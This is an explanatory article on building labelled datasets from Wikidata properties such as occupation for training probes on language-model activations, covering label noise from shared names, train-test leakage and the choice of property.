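# Wikidata properties such as occupation as labelled datasets for probing language models

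## Wikidata properties and probes

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers and the bots they write edit together, much as others edit Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts both, launched Wikidata in October 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Most entries describe a person, place or thing in a fixed form, such as "occupation: novelist" or "date of birth: 11 March 1952". A language model also contains information about many people and places, but it stores what it learned from its training text in millions or billions of numerical weights, where nobody can simply look it up.

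To examine a language model, researchers choose a Wikidata property such as occupation, find the names of people with a recorded occupation in ordinary text, and run that text through the model. They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the recorded occupation from the numbers the model computes at the name. If the probe predicts well for people outside its training data, those numbers carry information about occupation. Whether they represent occupation itself or only something correlated with it depends heavily on how the researchers chose their labels from Wikidata.

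### How Wikidata stores a fact

The Wikidata entry for Douglas Adams, the English author of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, is an *item* with the identifier Q42. Names can't serve as identifiers because different items can share one. The singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and his self-titled album (Q610926), for example, have the same label. According to Wikidata's *Help:Statements*, facts about an item are recorded as *statements*, each of which pairs a *property* with a value. In the help page's example, Marie Curie's item (Q7186) has the occupation property (P106) with the value physicist (Q169470). The same three identifiers are used in English, German, French and Polish.

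Wikidata's *occupation (P106)*, the page that defines the property, also gives its data type as "item", so an editor has to link to the entry for physicist rather than type the word as free text. Everyone whom editors have recorded as a physicist therefore has the same value, and one query finds them all. The page defines the property loosely, as "occupation of a person", and lists "job", "vocation" and "avocation" as alternative names, which suggests that the property covers more than paid work.

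Špaček (2025) reproduces Adams's long record in the readme of *wd-print*, a command-line tool for printing Wikidata items. A few of the record's statements show most of what the format allows.

| Property | Value | Dates | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| sex or gender (P21) | male | none | normal |
| date of birth (P569) | 11 March 1952 | none | normal |
| occupation (P106) | eight different items | one has a start date, 1979 | normal |
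| spouse (P26) | Jane Belson | 25 November 1991 to 11 May 2001 | normal |
| residence (P551) | Santa Barbara | until 11 May 2001 | normal |
| residence (P551) | two other places | one has a start date, 1957 | preferred |

The Entity Facts page *Douglas Adams*, which is drawn from Wikidata, lists eight occupations: writer, comedian, screenwriter, novelist, musician, children's writer, playwright and science fiction writer. All eight have the same rank, and according to Wikidata's help page, the display order has no meaning. The record therefore doesn't show that Adams was mainly a writer and much less a musician, which is a problem for anyone who needs a single label per person.

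The dates in the table are *qualifiers*, property-value pairs attached to the statement rather than to the person. Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014), in *Wikidata*, an early account of the project, explain the need for them with the population of Rome. The figure 2,651,040 is an estimate for 2010, and both the year and the method describe the claim about the population rather than Rome itself. Qualifiers are optional, and seven of Adams's eight occupations have no dates.

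Ranks determine which values a query returns by default. Every statement starts at normal rank, according to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*. Editors mark the most current value, or the one that best represents consensus, as preferred, and they mark values they know to be wrong as deprecated. An ordinary query returns only the preferred values, or the normal ones if there are no preferred values. For example, a default query for where Adams lived returns the two preferred places and omits Santa Barbara, where he died, although nothing is wrong with that statement. A researcher who wants every value that editors still accept has to request all ranks and then discard the deprecated values.

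A property can also lack a value. Wikidata's help page gives the example of Elizabeth I, who should have an explicit "no value" for child because she had no children. Shakespeare should have "unknown value" for date of birth because the date has not survived. Vrandečić and Krötzsch warn against treating these two entries as ordinary values, because a query for countries that share a neighbour would then pair Australia with Iceland, although neither has any neighbours. Much more often, a property has no statement because no editor has added one. Someone without "politician" under occupation may not be a politician, or may be one whose record is incomplete.

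Statements can also have references that point to their sources. Wikidata's purpose is to record what sources claim, even when the claims contradict each other. Vrandečić and Krötzsch counted about 43 million statements in August 2014, of which about 23 million had a reference. The database has since grown many times larger, but a Wikidata label still records what a source claimed, or what an editor entered without citing one.

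### What a probe reads

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Douglas Adams" might be two tokens and a rarer name five or six. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies transformer models, in which each layer reads a running total for the token (the residual stream) and adds its own output to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

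*Activations* are the numbers that the model computes inside one layer at one token. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations at "Adams" can reflect "Douglas" and anything earlier in the passage, but nothing later. If nothing in the earlier text indicates that Adams wrote novels, any trace of that fact in the activations at his name must come from the model's weights, which were learned in training. When a name spans several tokens, researchers can take the activations at one token or average them over the whole name. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that MLP neurons matter most at the last token of the name when a model recalls a fact.

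A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The output p estimates the probability that the label applies, for instance that the person is a politician. Real probes use hundreds or thousands of activations, but suppose there are only two, with weights 1.5 and −0.5, and b is −1. A name with activations 2.0 and 0.4 gets the sum 1.8, so p is about 0.86. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the probe predicts that the person is a politician. A name with activations 0.2 and 1.0 gets the sum −1.2, so p is about 0.23 and the probe predicts that the person is not a politician.

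Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on one part of the data. The language model doesn't change. A probe with thousands of weights can match its training examples by accident, so researchers evaluate it on examples they held back. Ideally those examples concern different people, not just different sentences. Otherwise the probe could score well by detecting Adams's name rather than a general sign of being a writer.

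A probe of this sort makes a single yes-or-no classification, so researchers split a property with many values into *one-versus-rest tasks*, one for each value. For example, one task is to distinguish politicians from every other occupation in the dataset.

Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe further with a *k-sparse probe*, which uses at most k neurons. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer, with one activation per token. At k = 1, the probe predicts the label from a single neuron. They argue that such a small probe has little capacity to memorise patterns that happen to accompany the label, and a successful probe also locates the information within the layer. However, the probe can still succeed by using a neuron that responds to one of those patterns rather than to the label.

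### Scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher tests a politician probe on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are politicians according to Wikidata. The counts below are invented.

| | Probe answers yes | Probe answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician in Wikidata | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Other occupation in Wikidata | 40 (false positives) | 860 (true negatives) | 900 |

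*Precision* is the share of yes answers that are right, which is 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67. *Recall* is the share of the politicians that the probe finds, which is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a probe that answered yes for everyone would have an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. Plain accuracy is 94% in this example, but a probe that always answered no would get 90%.

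Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main score, but also examine precision and recall separately for clues to what the chosen neurons respond to. High recall with low precision may mean the neurons respond to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall may mean they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text.

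*AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't use a cut-off. It is the probability that a random politician gets a higher p than a random person from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table of counts isn't enough to calculate the AUC. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a politician and a non-politician. In 68,800 of them (80 × 860), the politician is above the cut-off and the other person is below it, so the politician scores higher. In 800 (20 × 40), the reverse is true. The remaining 20,400 pairs could go either way, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99. An F1 in one paper and an AUC in another are therefore hard to compare, even for the same property.

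### Labels that nobody has to write

Every probe needs labelled examples, and paying people to annotate thousands of names is slow and expensive. Wikidata's editors have already labelled millions of people. Vrandečić and Krötzsch describe regular downloads of the whole database and legal terms that allow the widest possible reuse. The labels describe people, so they can be used with any model. Once researchers have matched names in a text to Wikidata items, they can run the same text through another model and only have to work out the token positions again before training new probes on the new activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this with seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and their more than 100 yes-or-no tasks included occupations from Wikidata.

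The database also supplies the negative examples, and these determine what a probe can distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues use politicians as an example. If the negatives are random tokens, a probe that has only found a signal for "person" will appear to detect politicians, because few random tokens concern people. Negatives from the same property, such as singers and footballers, rule out that explanation but not a signal for political content in general, which would also respond to the name of a party.

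Matching text to a database to get labels without annotating by hand predates the probing of language models. In *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction without Labeled Data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) wanted a classifier that could extract relations such as "born in" from sentences. They took pairs of entities from Freebase, a public database that Google later closed in favour of Wikidata, and found sentences that mention both. Their method, which they called *distant supervision*, assumes that such a sentence tends to express the relation recorded in the database. This assumption often fails. For example, Wikidata gives Cambridge as Adams's birthplace, but a sentence saying that he went to Cambridge in 1971 is about his education. The database itself can also be misleading. Vrandečić and Krötzsch report that Freebase classified Einstein as a "musical artist" because its rules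 offered no other way to refer to recordings of his speeches.

Probing relies on the same matching as distant supervision but uses the label differently. In distant supervision, the sentence should state the fact, because the classifier has to learn how sentences state it. In a probing dataset, the sentence only needs to contain the name. A sentence that also states the fact can spoil the test, because the activations may then reflect the words just before the name rather than anything the model learned in training.

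In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called LAMA ("language model analysis"). They rewrote facts, many of them from Wikidata, as sentences with a gap and checked which word the model ranked first. One such sentence might be "Douglas Adams was born in ___", with Cambridge as the right answer. They trained no classifier, so a correct answer comes from the model alone.

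Questioning a model and probing it can give different results. A model may fail a question because of its wording, or because it ranks "comedian" first where the test expects "novelist", while a probe trained on the model's activations still separates novelists from other people. But the probe learned from many labelled people which combination of activations goes with being a novelist, and the model may not use that combination when it produces text. A probe can also fail where the model answers correctly, perhaps because the information is in a different layer or in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. A successful probe shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label, but not that the model can answer the question.

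## Building an occupation dataset from Wikidata and the Pile

Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pile for passages of ordinary text that mention people whose occupation is in Wikidata. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte text collection that includes Wikipedia articles, court opinions, patents, scientific papers, emails and computer code. The seven models in the study belong to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The researchers took passages only from the Pile's test set, which was kept out of training. The models had therefore been trained on text about many of the same people, but not on these passages, unless the training set contained copies.

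The same procedure produced datasets for gender, political party and two other properties. Its steps are simple, but names shared by more than one person are a weakness.

### From Wikidata to labelled passages

The researchers started from a JSON dump, a machine-readable file of every Wikidata entry. Wikidata's public query service can't return millions of records at once, so collecting every person with a recorded occupation requires the dump. For each property, the researchers compiled a table in which each row holds a person's name and a value for that property, such as "Joan Hartwell, politician".

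When people in Wikidata share a name, a text search can't tell them apart, so the name needs a single label. Gurnee and colleagues kept the item with the most properties, as a rough guide to relevance. Well-known people tend to have fuller records, and a text that mentions a name is more likely to refer to its best-known bearer. For example, if a politician with 42 properties and a singer with 11 were both named Joan Hartwell, the singer would be dropped and every mention of "Joan Hartwell" in the dataset would be labelled "politician".

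Next, the researchers searched the Pile's test set for every name in the table and discarded names that they found only once. They don't give a reason, but this probably removes many obscure people, about whom a model has had little chance to learn. Suppose "Joan Hartwell" occurs seven times. All seven passages get the label "politician", although only five concern the politician. One of the others concerns the singer, and the other is a court opinion that mentions a witness of the same name, who has no Wikidata item.

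The researchers then cut each passage to 128 tokens, with the name at the end. Dropping the text after the name loses no relevant information, because that text cannot affect the activations at the name. The fixed length also makes it easier to run thousands of passages through a model together. When a name had too little text before it, the researchers filled the gap with padding. The occupation passages contain about 113 tokens of real text on average, which can include clues to the person's occupation, such as "Senator" just before the name.

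No name may appear more than three times in a dataset, because Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find neurons that reflect general knowledge rather than individual people. Without a limit, passages containing one president's name could make up a large share of the politician examples, and a neuron that responds only to that name would score well. In the example, the limit removes four of the seven Hartwell passages. The paper doesn't specify how the researchers chose which passages to keep. If they chose at random, the chance that at least one of the three remaining passages concerns the wrong person is 1 − (5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5), or 71%.

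The probe uses only the activations at the surname. If the tokenizer splits the name into "Joan", "Hart" and "well", the probe gets the activations at "Hart" and "well". The researchers did this to reduce the influence of first names, which correlate with some of the properties, above all gender. Some influence can remain, because the activations at "Hart" can still reflect "Joan". The researchers don't specify how they combined the activations for surnames with several tokens, but for features that span several tokens they generally suggest taking the mean or maximum of each neuron's activations.

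### The five collections

The procedure produced 26,000 passages in five collections.

| Collection | Values | Passages | Average tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | female, male | 6,000 | 115 |
| Alive | true, false | 6,000 | 115 |
| Occupation | actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer | 6,000 | 113 |
| Athlete | American football, association football, baseball, basketball or ice hockey player | 5,000 | 115 |
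| Political party | Democratic, Republican | 3,000 | 113 |

Each name has at most three passages, so the occupation collection must contain at least 2,000 different names and the party collection at least 1,000. The totals are rounder than a text search would be likely to produce, so the researchers presumably sampled down to a target, perhaps 1,000 passages for each occupation and each sport, although they don't describe this step.

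The non-politicians in the occupation collection are all actors, athletes, journalists, researchers or singers. A probe that separates politicians from these five groups may still fail on judges or generals, because it wasn't trained to tell politicians from them. The narrower athlete collection contains only current and former professional athletes, so a neuron that responds equally to all athletes can't identify the baseball players. Its texts can still contain cruder clues, such as the name of a baseball team a few words earlier.

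### Wrong labels from shared names

Two of the seven Hartwell passages concern someone other than the politician. Over a whole dataset, the share of wrong labels from this cause is

wrong labels = q × d

where q is the share of mentions that refer to someone other than the person in the table, and d is the share of those other people who have a different value for the property. Suppose that 10% of mentions refer to someone else and that 80% of those people have another occupation. Then 8% of the labels are wrong, or 480 of the 6,000 passages. Even a probe that always identified the true occupation would agree with the labels only 92% of the time, and the remaining 8% would count as its mistakes. Label noise is also one of the four difficult conditions for probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

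The same q produces very different rates of wrong labels for different properties. Two people called Joan Hartwell are probably both women, so if only 2% of the other people differ in gender, the share of wrong gender labels is 0.2%. Sharing a name doesn't make two people similarly likely to share an occupation. Party is worse still, because most people who share a name with a member of Congress are not politicians, and neither "Democratic" nor "Republican" is a sensible label for them. A high score for gender is therefore weak evidence that the labels for occupation or party are correct.

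The table contains only people with a value for the property in question, so it misses some shared names. If the best-known Joan Hartwell had no recorded occupation, the rule about the number of properties couldn't select her. People without a Wikidata item are a larger gap. The Pile includes court opinions and emails from the energy company Enron, and many of the people in them were never public figures. The limit of three passages per name prevents a very common name from adding hundreds of wrong labels.

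Many people in Wikidata share a name. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) looked for names that several Wikidata items share and built test questions about each item. They called each group of items an AmbER set, short for "ambiguous entity retrieval". Their collection of people has 2,093 names, with about three people per name. Yoko Ono, for example, is the name of both the artist and a judoka. The real number of shared names must be much higher, because the researchers required a clear gap in popularity between the best-known person and the next, and a distinguishing fact near the start of a person's Wikipedia article.

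They then tested whether search systems could find the article about the right person, using questions that each contain a clue to who is meant. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" refers to a trombonist, not the president. BLINK, an *entity linker* (software that matches a name in text to a particular entry), still ranked the president's article first and the trombonist's sixth.

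The table gives the results for questions about people. The best-known person is the one whose Wikipedia article had the most views in October 2019.

| System | Right article first: best-known person | Right article first: others with the name | Namesake ranked above the right article: best-known person | Namesake ranked above the right article: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
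| DPR (learned text similarity) | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (entity linker) | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (entity linker) | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Every system did worse on the less popular people. Bootleg, the best of the four, got every question right for only 36.1% of the names. Chen and colleagues also gave seven people about 120 questions, some about people and others about films, songs and other things, with three candidate articles for each. On the questions about people, the seven chose the right article every time, and Bootleg did so 79.6% of the time. The systems were therefore failing to use clues that were sufficient to identify the right person.

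The rule of keeping the item with the most properties ignores clues about which person a mention refers to. If better-known people have more properties, the rule assigns every mention of a shared name to the best-known person, even when it refers to someone else. No rule that considers only the name can avoid these errors. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), which reuses the AmbER groups, treats a question that contains only the shared name as ambiguous because it could reasonably refer to several of the people.

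None of this gives a value for q. Chen and colleagues wrote their questions to cover less popular people, who may rarely appear in ordinary text. If 97% of the passages with "Yoko Ono" in the Pile concern the artist, the simple rule is adequate for that name. The rate could also vary a lot between kinds of text. A senator's name probably refers to the senator in a news report but to someone else in a medical abstract.

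The most direct way to estimate the label error rate is to read a random sample of passages and check who each one is about. Checking 200 passages would take perhaps a day, and if 16 labels were wrong, the estimate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a check, although they warn that probing is highly sensitive to anomalies and spurious correlations in the dataset.

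### Other ways to match names

Exact matching is the cheapest of several methods, and each of the others avoids some of its errors.

| Method | Cost | What it misses | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name matching | A text search | "Ms Hartwell", "J. Hartwell", pronouns, misspellings | Assigns every mention of a name to one person |
| Wikipedia hyperlinks | Little, since editors have already made the links | Unlinked mentions and all text outside Wikipedia | Occasional links to the wrong article |
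| Entity linking | Running another model over the text | Names it doesn't recognise, people without an entry | Tends to choose the better-known person |
| T-REx, an existing dataset | A download | Text outside the introductions of Wikipedia articles | Some sentences don't state the fact attached to them |

A Wikipedia hyperlink records an editor's judgement about who a name refers to. If an editor links "Joan Hartwell" to the singer's article, the mention can be matched to the singer's Wikidata item rather than to that of the politician with the same name. However, these links cover a narrow range of text. Editors usually link a person only at the first mention in an article, and Wikipedia has a distinctive style, so a probe that works on encyclopedia articles may not work on emails or court opinions.

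Entity linkers can process any text. The AmbER results suggest that they reduce the errors from shared names without removing them, and that most of the remaining errors, like those of exact matching, assign the name to the more famous person. Linking may work better on the Pile than these results suggest, because a window of 128 tokens usually offers more context than a one-line question, and BLINK and Bootleg both date from 2020.

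Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) built *T-REx* by combining entity linking with distant supervision. They used the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight to identify the people, places and things in 4.6 million introductions to English Wikipedia articles, then matched sentences to Wikidata facts. The resulting dataset covers 3.09 million introductions, about 11 million matched facts and more than 600 properties.

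The researchers tried three rules for deciding that a sentence expresses a fact. The loosest rule accepts any fact whose item and value both appear in the sentence, including references by pronoun. It produced 11.1 million matches, and 88% of a sample were correct. For example, it wrongly matched a sentence about David Bowie's birth in London, which also mentions his mother, to a claim that she died in London. A stricter rule also requires words for the property itself, such as "born in". It produced only 1.2 million matches, but 95.7% were correct.

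The most accurate rule, at 97.8%, doesn't require the person's name. Every sentence in an article's introduction is treated as being about the article's subject, so a sentence only has to mention the other part of the fact, such as the occupation. This works because sentences in an introduction are rarely about anything else. The rule produced 5.2 million matches, but it is less useful for probing because many of the matched sentences refer to the person only as "he" or "she", and probing requires a name.

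These accuracy figures come from paid online workers, who checked 2,600 matches from 700 introductions, with at least five workers checking each one. For occupation, the loosest rule was correct 90% of the time, the stricter one 94%, and the rule that assumes the subject 100%. Accuracy varies widely by property. Under the loosest rule, only 14% of the matches for "shares border with" were correct.

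However, the workers marked a match as correct only if the text explicitly stated the fact, which a probing example doesn't need to do. They would reject "Joan Hartwell lost the vote" as a match for "occupation: politician", although it is a good probing example if it refers to the right Joan Hartwell. They would accept "The politician Joan Hartwell", but it reveals the occupation before the name. Opening sentences in Wikipedia mostly avoid this problem because they usually put the name first, as in "David Bowie was an English singer". With so little text before "Bowie", though, the probe would mainly test what the model associates with the bare name.

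Elsahar and colleagues also criticise simple name matching, which they blame for the bias and poor coverage of an earlier dataset. That dataset matched *New York Times* articles to Freebase by searching for Freebase's labels. It contained only 39,000 matched facts, and 30.7% of them concerned a single relation, which country a place is in.

For a probing dataset, poor coverage matters less than it did for them. Researchers need only a few thousand passages, so they can miss most of the mentions in the Pile, but every wrong label damages the test. The simplest improvement is therefore to discard any name that belongs to two or more Wikidata items, instead of choosing between them. That would remove both Hartwells, but it would also bias the dataset towards people with unusual names, and it would not exclude the witness in the court case, who has no item. Researchers could also run an entity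 linker on the passages found by exact matching and keep only those where the two methods agree. The linker would then process thousands of passages rather than the whole test set.

### Names in both training and test data

Gurnee and colleagues took all their passages from the Pile's test set and held some out as their own test set, on which they report scores. They don't say whether they kept all the passages containing the same name on one side of this split. If they didn't, some scores may be too high.

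Suppose the researchers assigned each passage at random, with 80% going to training and 20% to testing. For a name with three passages, a test passage would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of sharing its name with at least one training passage. For a name with two passages, the chance would be 80%. Most names probably have two or three passages, because the researchers discarded names they found only once. Nearly everyone in the test set would therefore also appear in the training set, and the probe could succeed by learning which occupation goes with each name, such as "politician" with "Hartwell".

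Such a leak would also hide the wrong labels. A passage about the singer in the test data would still be labelled "politician", so a probe that has memorised the name would be scored as correct, while a probe that detects singers would be scored as incorrect.

How much a leak raises the score depends on the size of the probe. A probe with one neuron has only one weight and a constant, so it can't store 2,000 names. At most, its neuron might happen to respond to a few of them, and the limit of three passages per name keeps the benefit small. The researchers also trained probes with up to 256 neurons, which can memorise more. A probe on every neuron in one layer of the study's largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, would have 16,384 weights, more than the number of passages in the collection. A leak could therefore inflate the results from large probes, but it should have little effect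 on the best single-neuron results.

The standard remedy is to divide the names, rather than the passages, between training and testing, but that isn't quite enough for this dataset. The probe uses activations at the surname, so if Joan Hartwell's brother Peter is also a politician, the two share those tokens as well as a label. Political and acting families are common, so it is safer to keep everyone with the same surname on the same side of the split. Passages from the same document should also stay together, because neighbouring names in a list of baseball players, for example, have the same label and almost the same 128 tokens before them. Researchers who have already divided their data at random can repeat the test with no surnames or documents shared between training and testing. A large drop in the score suggests that the probe had relied on familiar names or passages.

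## Which properties make good labels

Even when researchers match every name to the right person, the property they choose can still make a poor label. Six questions help to assess a property in advance:

- Do enough people have a recorded value?
- Are there only a few values, or can researchers group them?
- Does each person have a single value?
- Does the value stay the same over time?
- Does a missing value mean anything?
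- Does ordinary text commonly reveal the value?

A language model can learn only what its training text contains. News reports often mention that someone is a politician but rarely give the person's date of birth.

The table applies these questions to seven properties. The answers are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Enough people | Few values | One value each | Stable | Meaning of a missing value | Revealed by text |
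|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender (P21) | Yes | Yes, almost always male or female | Almost always | Usually | None | Constantly, by pronouns and first names |
| Occupation (P106) | Yes, among well-known people | No, but groups are possible | Often not | Mostly, but careers change | None | Usually |
| Sport (P641) | Mainly athletes | No, but a few sports can serve as classes | Usually | Usually | Little | Usually, for athletes |
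| Political party (P102) | Mainly politicians | Yes, within one country | Not over a whole career | No | Unclear: no party, or no record | Mostly in political news |
| Alive or dead (from date of death, P570) | Yes | Yes, two | Yes | Changes once | Suggests the person is alive | Often, for well-known people |
| Citizenship (P27) | Fewer than half | No, but regions are possible | Not always | Mostly, but states disappear | None | Often only indirectly |
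| Date of birth (P569) | Yes, among well-known people | No, it is a date | Almost always | Yes | None | Mostly in biographies |

Date of birth meets most of the criteria for a good label, but it is better suited to a regression that predicts the year than to a yes-or-no task. Missing values are a problem for every property, which is another reason to take the negative examples for "politician" from people with a different recorded occupation.

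### How many people have a value

For *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026), Kronk downloaded the records of about 6.5 million people in August 2026. All of them had an English label, so the query may have missed people without one. Kronk also analysed occupation but doesn't report how many of the records list one. The best available figure covers only the 4,325 speakers in the German parliament studied in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026).

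The next table compares these two sources with two others. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) covers the 2.56 million people then in Wikidata. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) covers 1,640 people whose biographies Wikipedia's editors list as especially important.

| Property | All people, 2015 | Kronk's sample, 2026 | German parliamentary speakers | Very prominent people |
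|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 89.4% | 80.3% | about 98–100% | – |
| Occupation | – | – | about 98–100% | – |
| Date of birth | 57.9% | – | about 98–100% | 99.9% |
| Citizenship | 41.4% | 38.3% | – | – |
| Date of death | 28.8% | – | at least 51% | 93.8% |

The figures in the last column somewhat overstate coverage, because the researchers had already filtered out 289 of the 1,929 people on the list. Even so, well-known people clearly have much fuller records. A probing dataset consists of people whose names occur in ordinary text, so its coverage should be closer to the two columns on the right than to the figures for Wikidata as a whole. But prominence doesn't help with every property. Only about 24% of the German speakers have a value for "educated at".

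Kronk tested seven properties, including occupation, gender and citizenship, and for each one rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random. People with a recorded occupation therefore differ systematically from people without one, so a dataset that requires an occupation won't be representative of everyone in Wikidata.

### Who is in the data

Women make up 28.7% of the people with a stated gender in Kronk's sample, compared with 15.6% in 2015. The share varies enormously by occupation:

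| Occupation | Women |
|---|---|
| Baseball players | 0.6% |
| Physicists | 11.2% |
| Opera singers | 50.2% |
| Nurses | 81.4% |

*Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a systematic review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites evidence that the database has many more male-dominated occupations than female-dominated ones. A probe trained to predict occupation can therefore gain accuracy by detecting gender instead.

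The regional skew is also large. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements but 14% of the world's population. The most common countries of citizenship are the United States (9.5%), Germany (6.5%) and Japan (6.5%).

Requiring a particular property, such as date of death, can make the gender skew worse. The *Age dataset* (2022) contains 1.22 million notable people who have died, of whom about 107,000, or 9%, are women. Researchers who want equal numbers of men and women would have to discard most of the men.

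Text adds its own skew, because some people appear in it far more often than others. In *Quotegraph*, Čuljak, West and colleagues (2025) built a network of who mentions whom in quotations from English-language news articles published between 2008 and 2020. It links 528,000 people, each with a Wikidata item, through 8.63 million mentions. When they counted people once for every link, about 87% were men and 48.4% were from the United States. Sportspeople were the largest occupational group.

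Kronk doesn't rank occupations by size, so these news figures don't show which occupations are most common in Wikidata. They may be more useful for a dataset built from news, where the number of mentions matters as well as the number of people. Gurnee and colleagues' limit of three passages per name only reduces the effect of mention counts, because people who appear in no text are still excluded.

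### People with several occupations

Many people have more than one correct value for a property. *KAMEL*, a dataset for testing what language models know, gives the example of Barack Obama, who speaks both English and Indonesian according to Wikidata. If a test accepts only English, a model that ranks Indonesian first gets no credit for a true answer.

Occupation has the same problem on a larger scale. The six occupations in the 2023 collection average 17%, or one sixth, of the passages each, so each passage apparently has exactly one of them. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how they chose a label for people with several occupations. If they labelled an actor who became a senator as a politician, that person would be a negative example in the actor task, and a neuron's correct response to them as an actor would appear to be wrong.

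Čuljak and colleagues faced the same choice in *Quotegraph*, though it isn't a probing dataset. They sorted occupations into broad domains using Wikidata's "subclass of" property (P279), which links a narrow category to a wider one. They started from each of a person's occupations and followed these links upwards to see whether they reached one of five top-level occupations.

| Domain | Top-level occupations |
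|---|---|
| Art | artist, creator |
| Politics | politician, lawyer |
| Sport | sportsman |
| Other | none of the above |

This works well for Douglas Adams. At least one of his eight occupations, writer, leads to "artist", and none of them is obviously political or athletic, so he gets the single label "art" without anyone having to decide whether he was mainly a novelist or a comedian.

Wikidata lists Donald Trump as a politician, but also as an actor and a writer, both of which fall under "artist". Without another rule, he would count as both an artist and a politician. Čuljak and colleagues count people as artists only if they have no occupation in politics or sport, so Trump counts only as a politician. They allow other overlaps, so a footballer who later practised law belongs to both sport and politics.

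Under the extra rule, "art" covers only people with an artistic occupation and no recorded career in politics, law or sport. A novelist who once worked as a lawyer moves from "art" to "politics", even if she never ran for office. In a probing experiment, she would be a negative example for art, although the activations at her name might well reflect her novels. The label also depends on how complete the record is, because she would have stayed in "art" if no editor had added "lawyer".

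Broad domains also make it harder to tell what a probe has detected. A probe trained to detect this version of "politics" could succeed by responding to legal language, because lawyers count as positives. Narrower labels make this less likely but have fewer examples each. Volunteers maintain the hierarchy, and a single edit near the top can move every occupation below it, so researchers need to keep the version they used.

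A simpler solution is to keep only people who have exactly one of the chosen occupations. This produces cleaner labels but removes many of the people with the fullest records, who are often the ones a model is most likely to have information about.

### Labels that depend on the date

If a politician changes party, a single label for the whole career will be wrong for part of it. Čuljak and colleagues instead assign a party to each quotation by comparing its date with the start and end dates of the speaker's party memberships in Wikidata.

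Suppose Joan Hartwell left the Democrats for the Republicans in September 2008, but Wikidata gives only the year. The researchers use the earliest day an incomplete date allows, so they would date the switch to 1 January 2008.

| Date of quotation | Actual party | Label if Wikidata gives the year | Label if Wikidata gives no dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Democratic | Democratic | Republican, if listed last |
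| March 2008 | Democratic | Republican | Republican, if listed last |
| March 2010 | Republican | Republican | Republican, if listed last |

The last column follows from another of their rules. If Wikidata gives no dates, they choose the party listed last, reasoning that it is probably the most recent. This may often work, but the order of values in Wikidata has no meaning.

Labels that depend on the date also change what a probe has to detect. If Hartwell is labelled a Democrat in one passage and a Republican in another, a probe can't get both right from her name alone, so the activations would also have to reflect when each passage was written. News articles usually have a publication date, but many of the emails, web pages and other documents researchers might search lack a reliable one. To test knowledge about people rather than dates, researchers could exclude anyone who has belonged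 to more than one party.

Other properties are unreliable because their values have not been updated. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of test questions based on lesser-known Wikidata facts, in which about 75% of the questions about company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. The figure comes from one set of difficult questions and may not hold for headquarters in general, but it is high enough to make the property risky to use as a label.

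The audit also found values that didn't match the property's apparent meaning. For some sculptures, the "creator" was the foundry that cast the bronze, as with Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*, which Wikidata credited to Susse Frères. Updating wouldn't correct such a label, but reading a few dozen records before choosing the property would probably reveal the problem.

Citizenship raises a related problem because countries can cease to exist. Čuljak and colleagues keep all of a person's nationalities but ignore former states such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. This prevents the same person from being labelled both "Soviet" and "Russian". However, someone whose only recorded citizenship is Soviet then has no nationality label, which removes some older people from a dataset.

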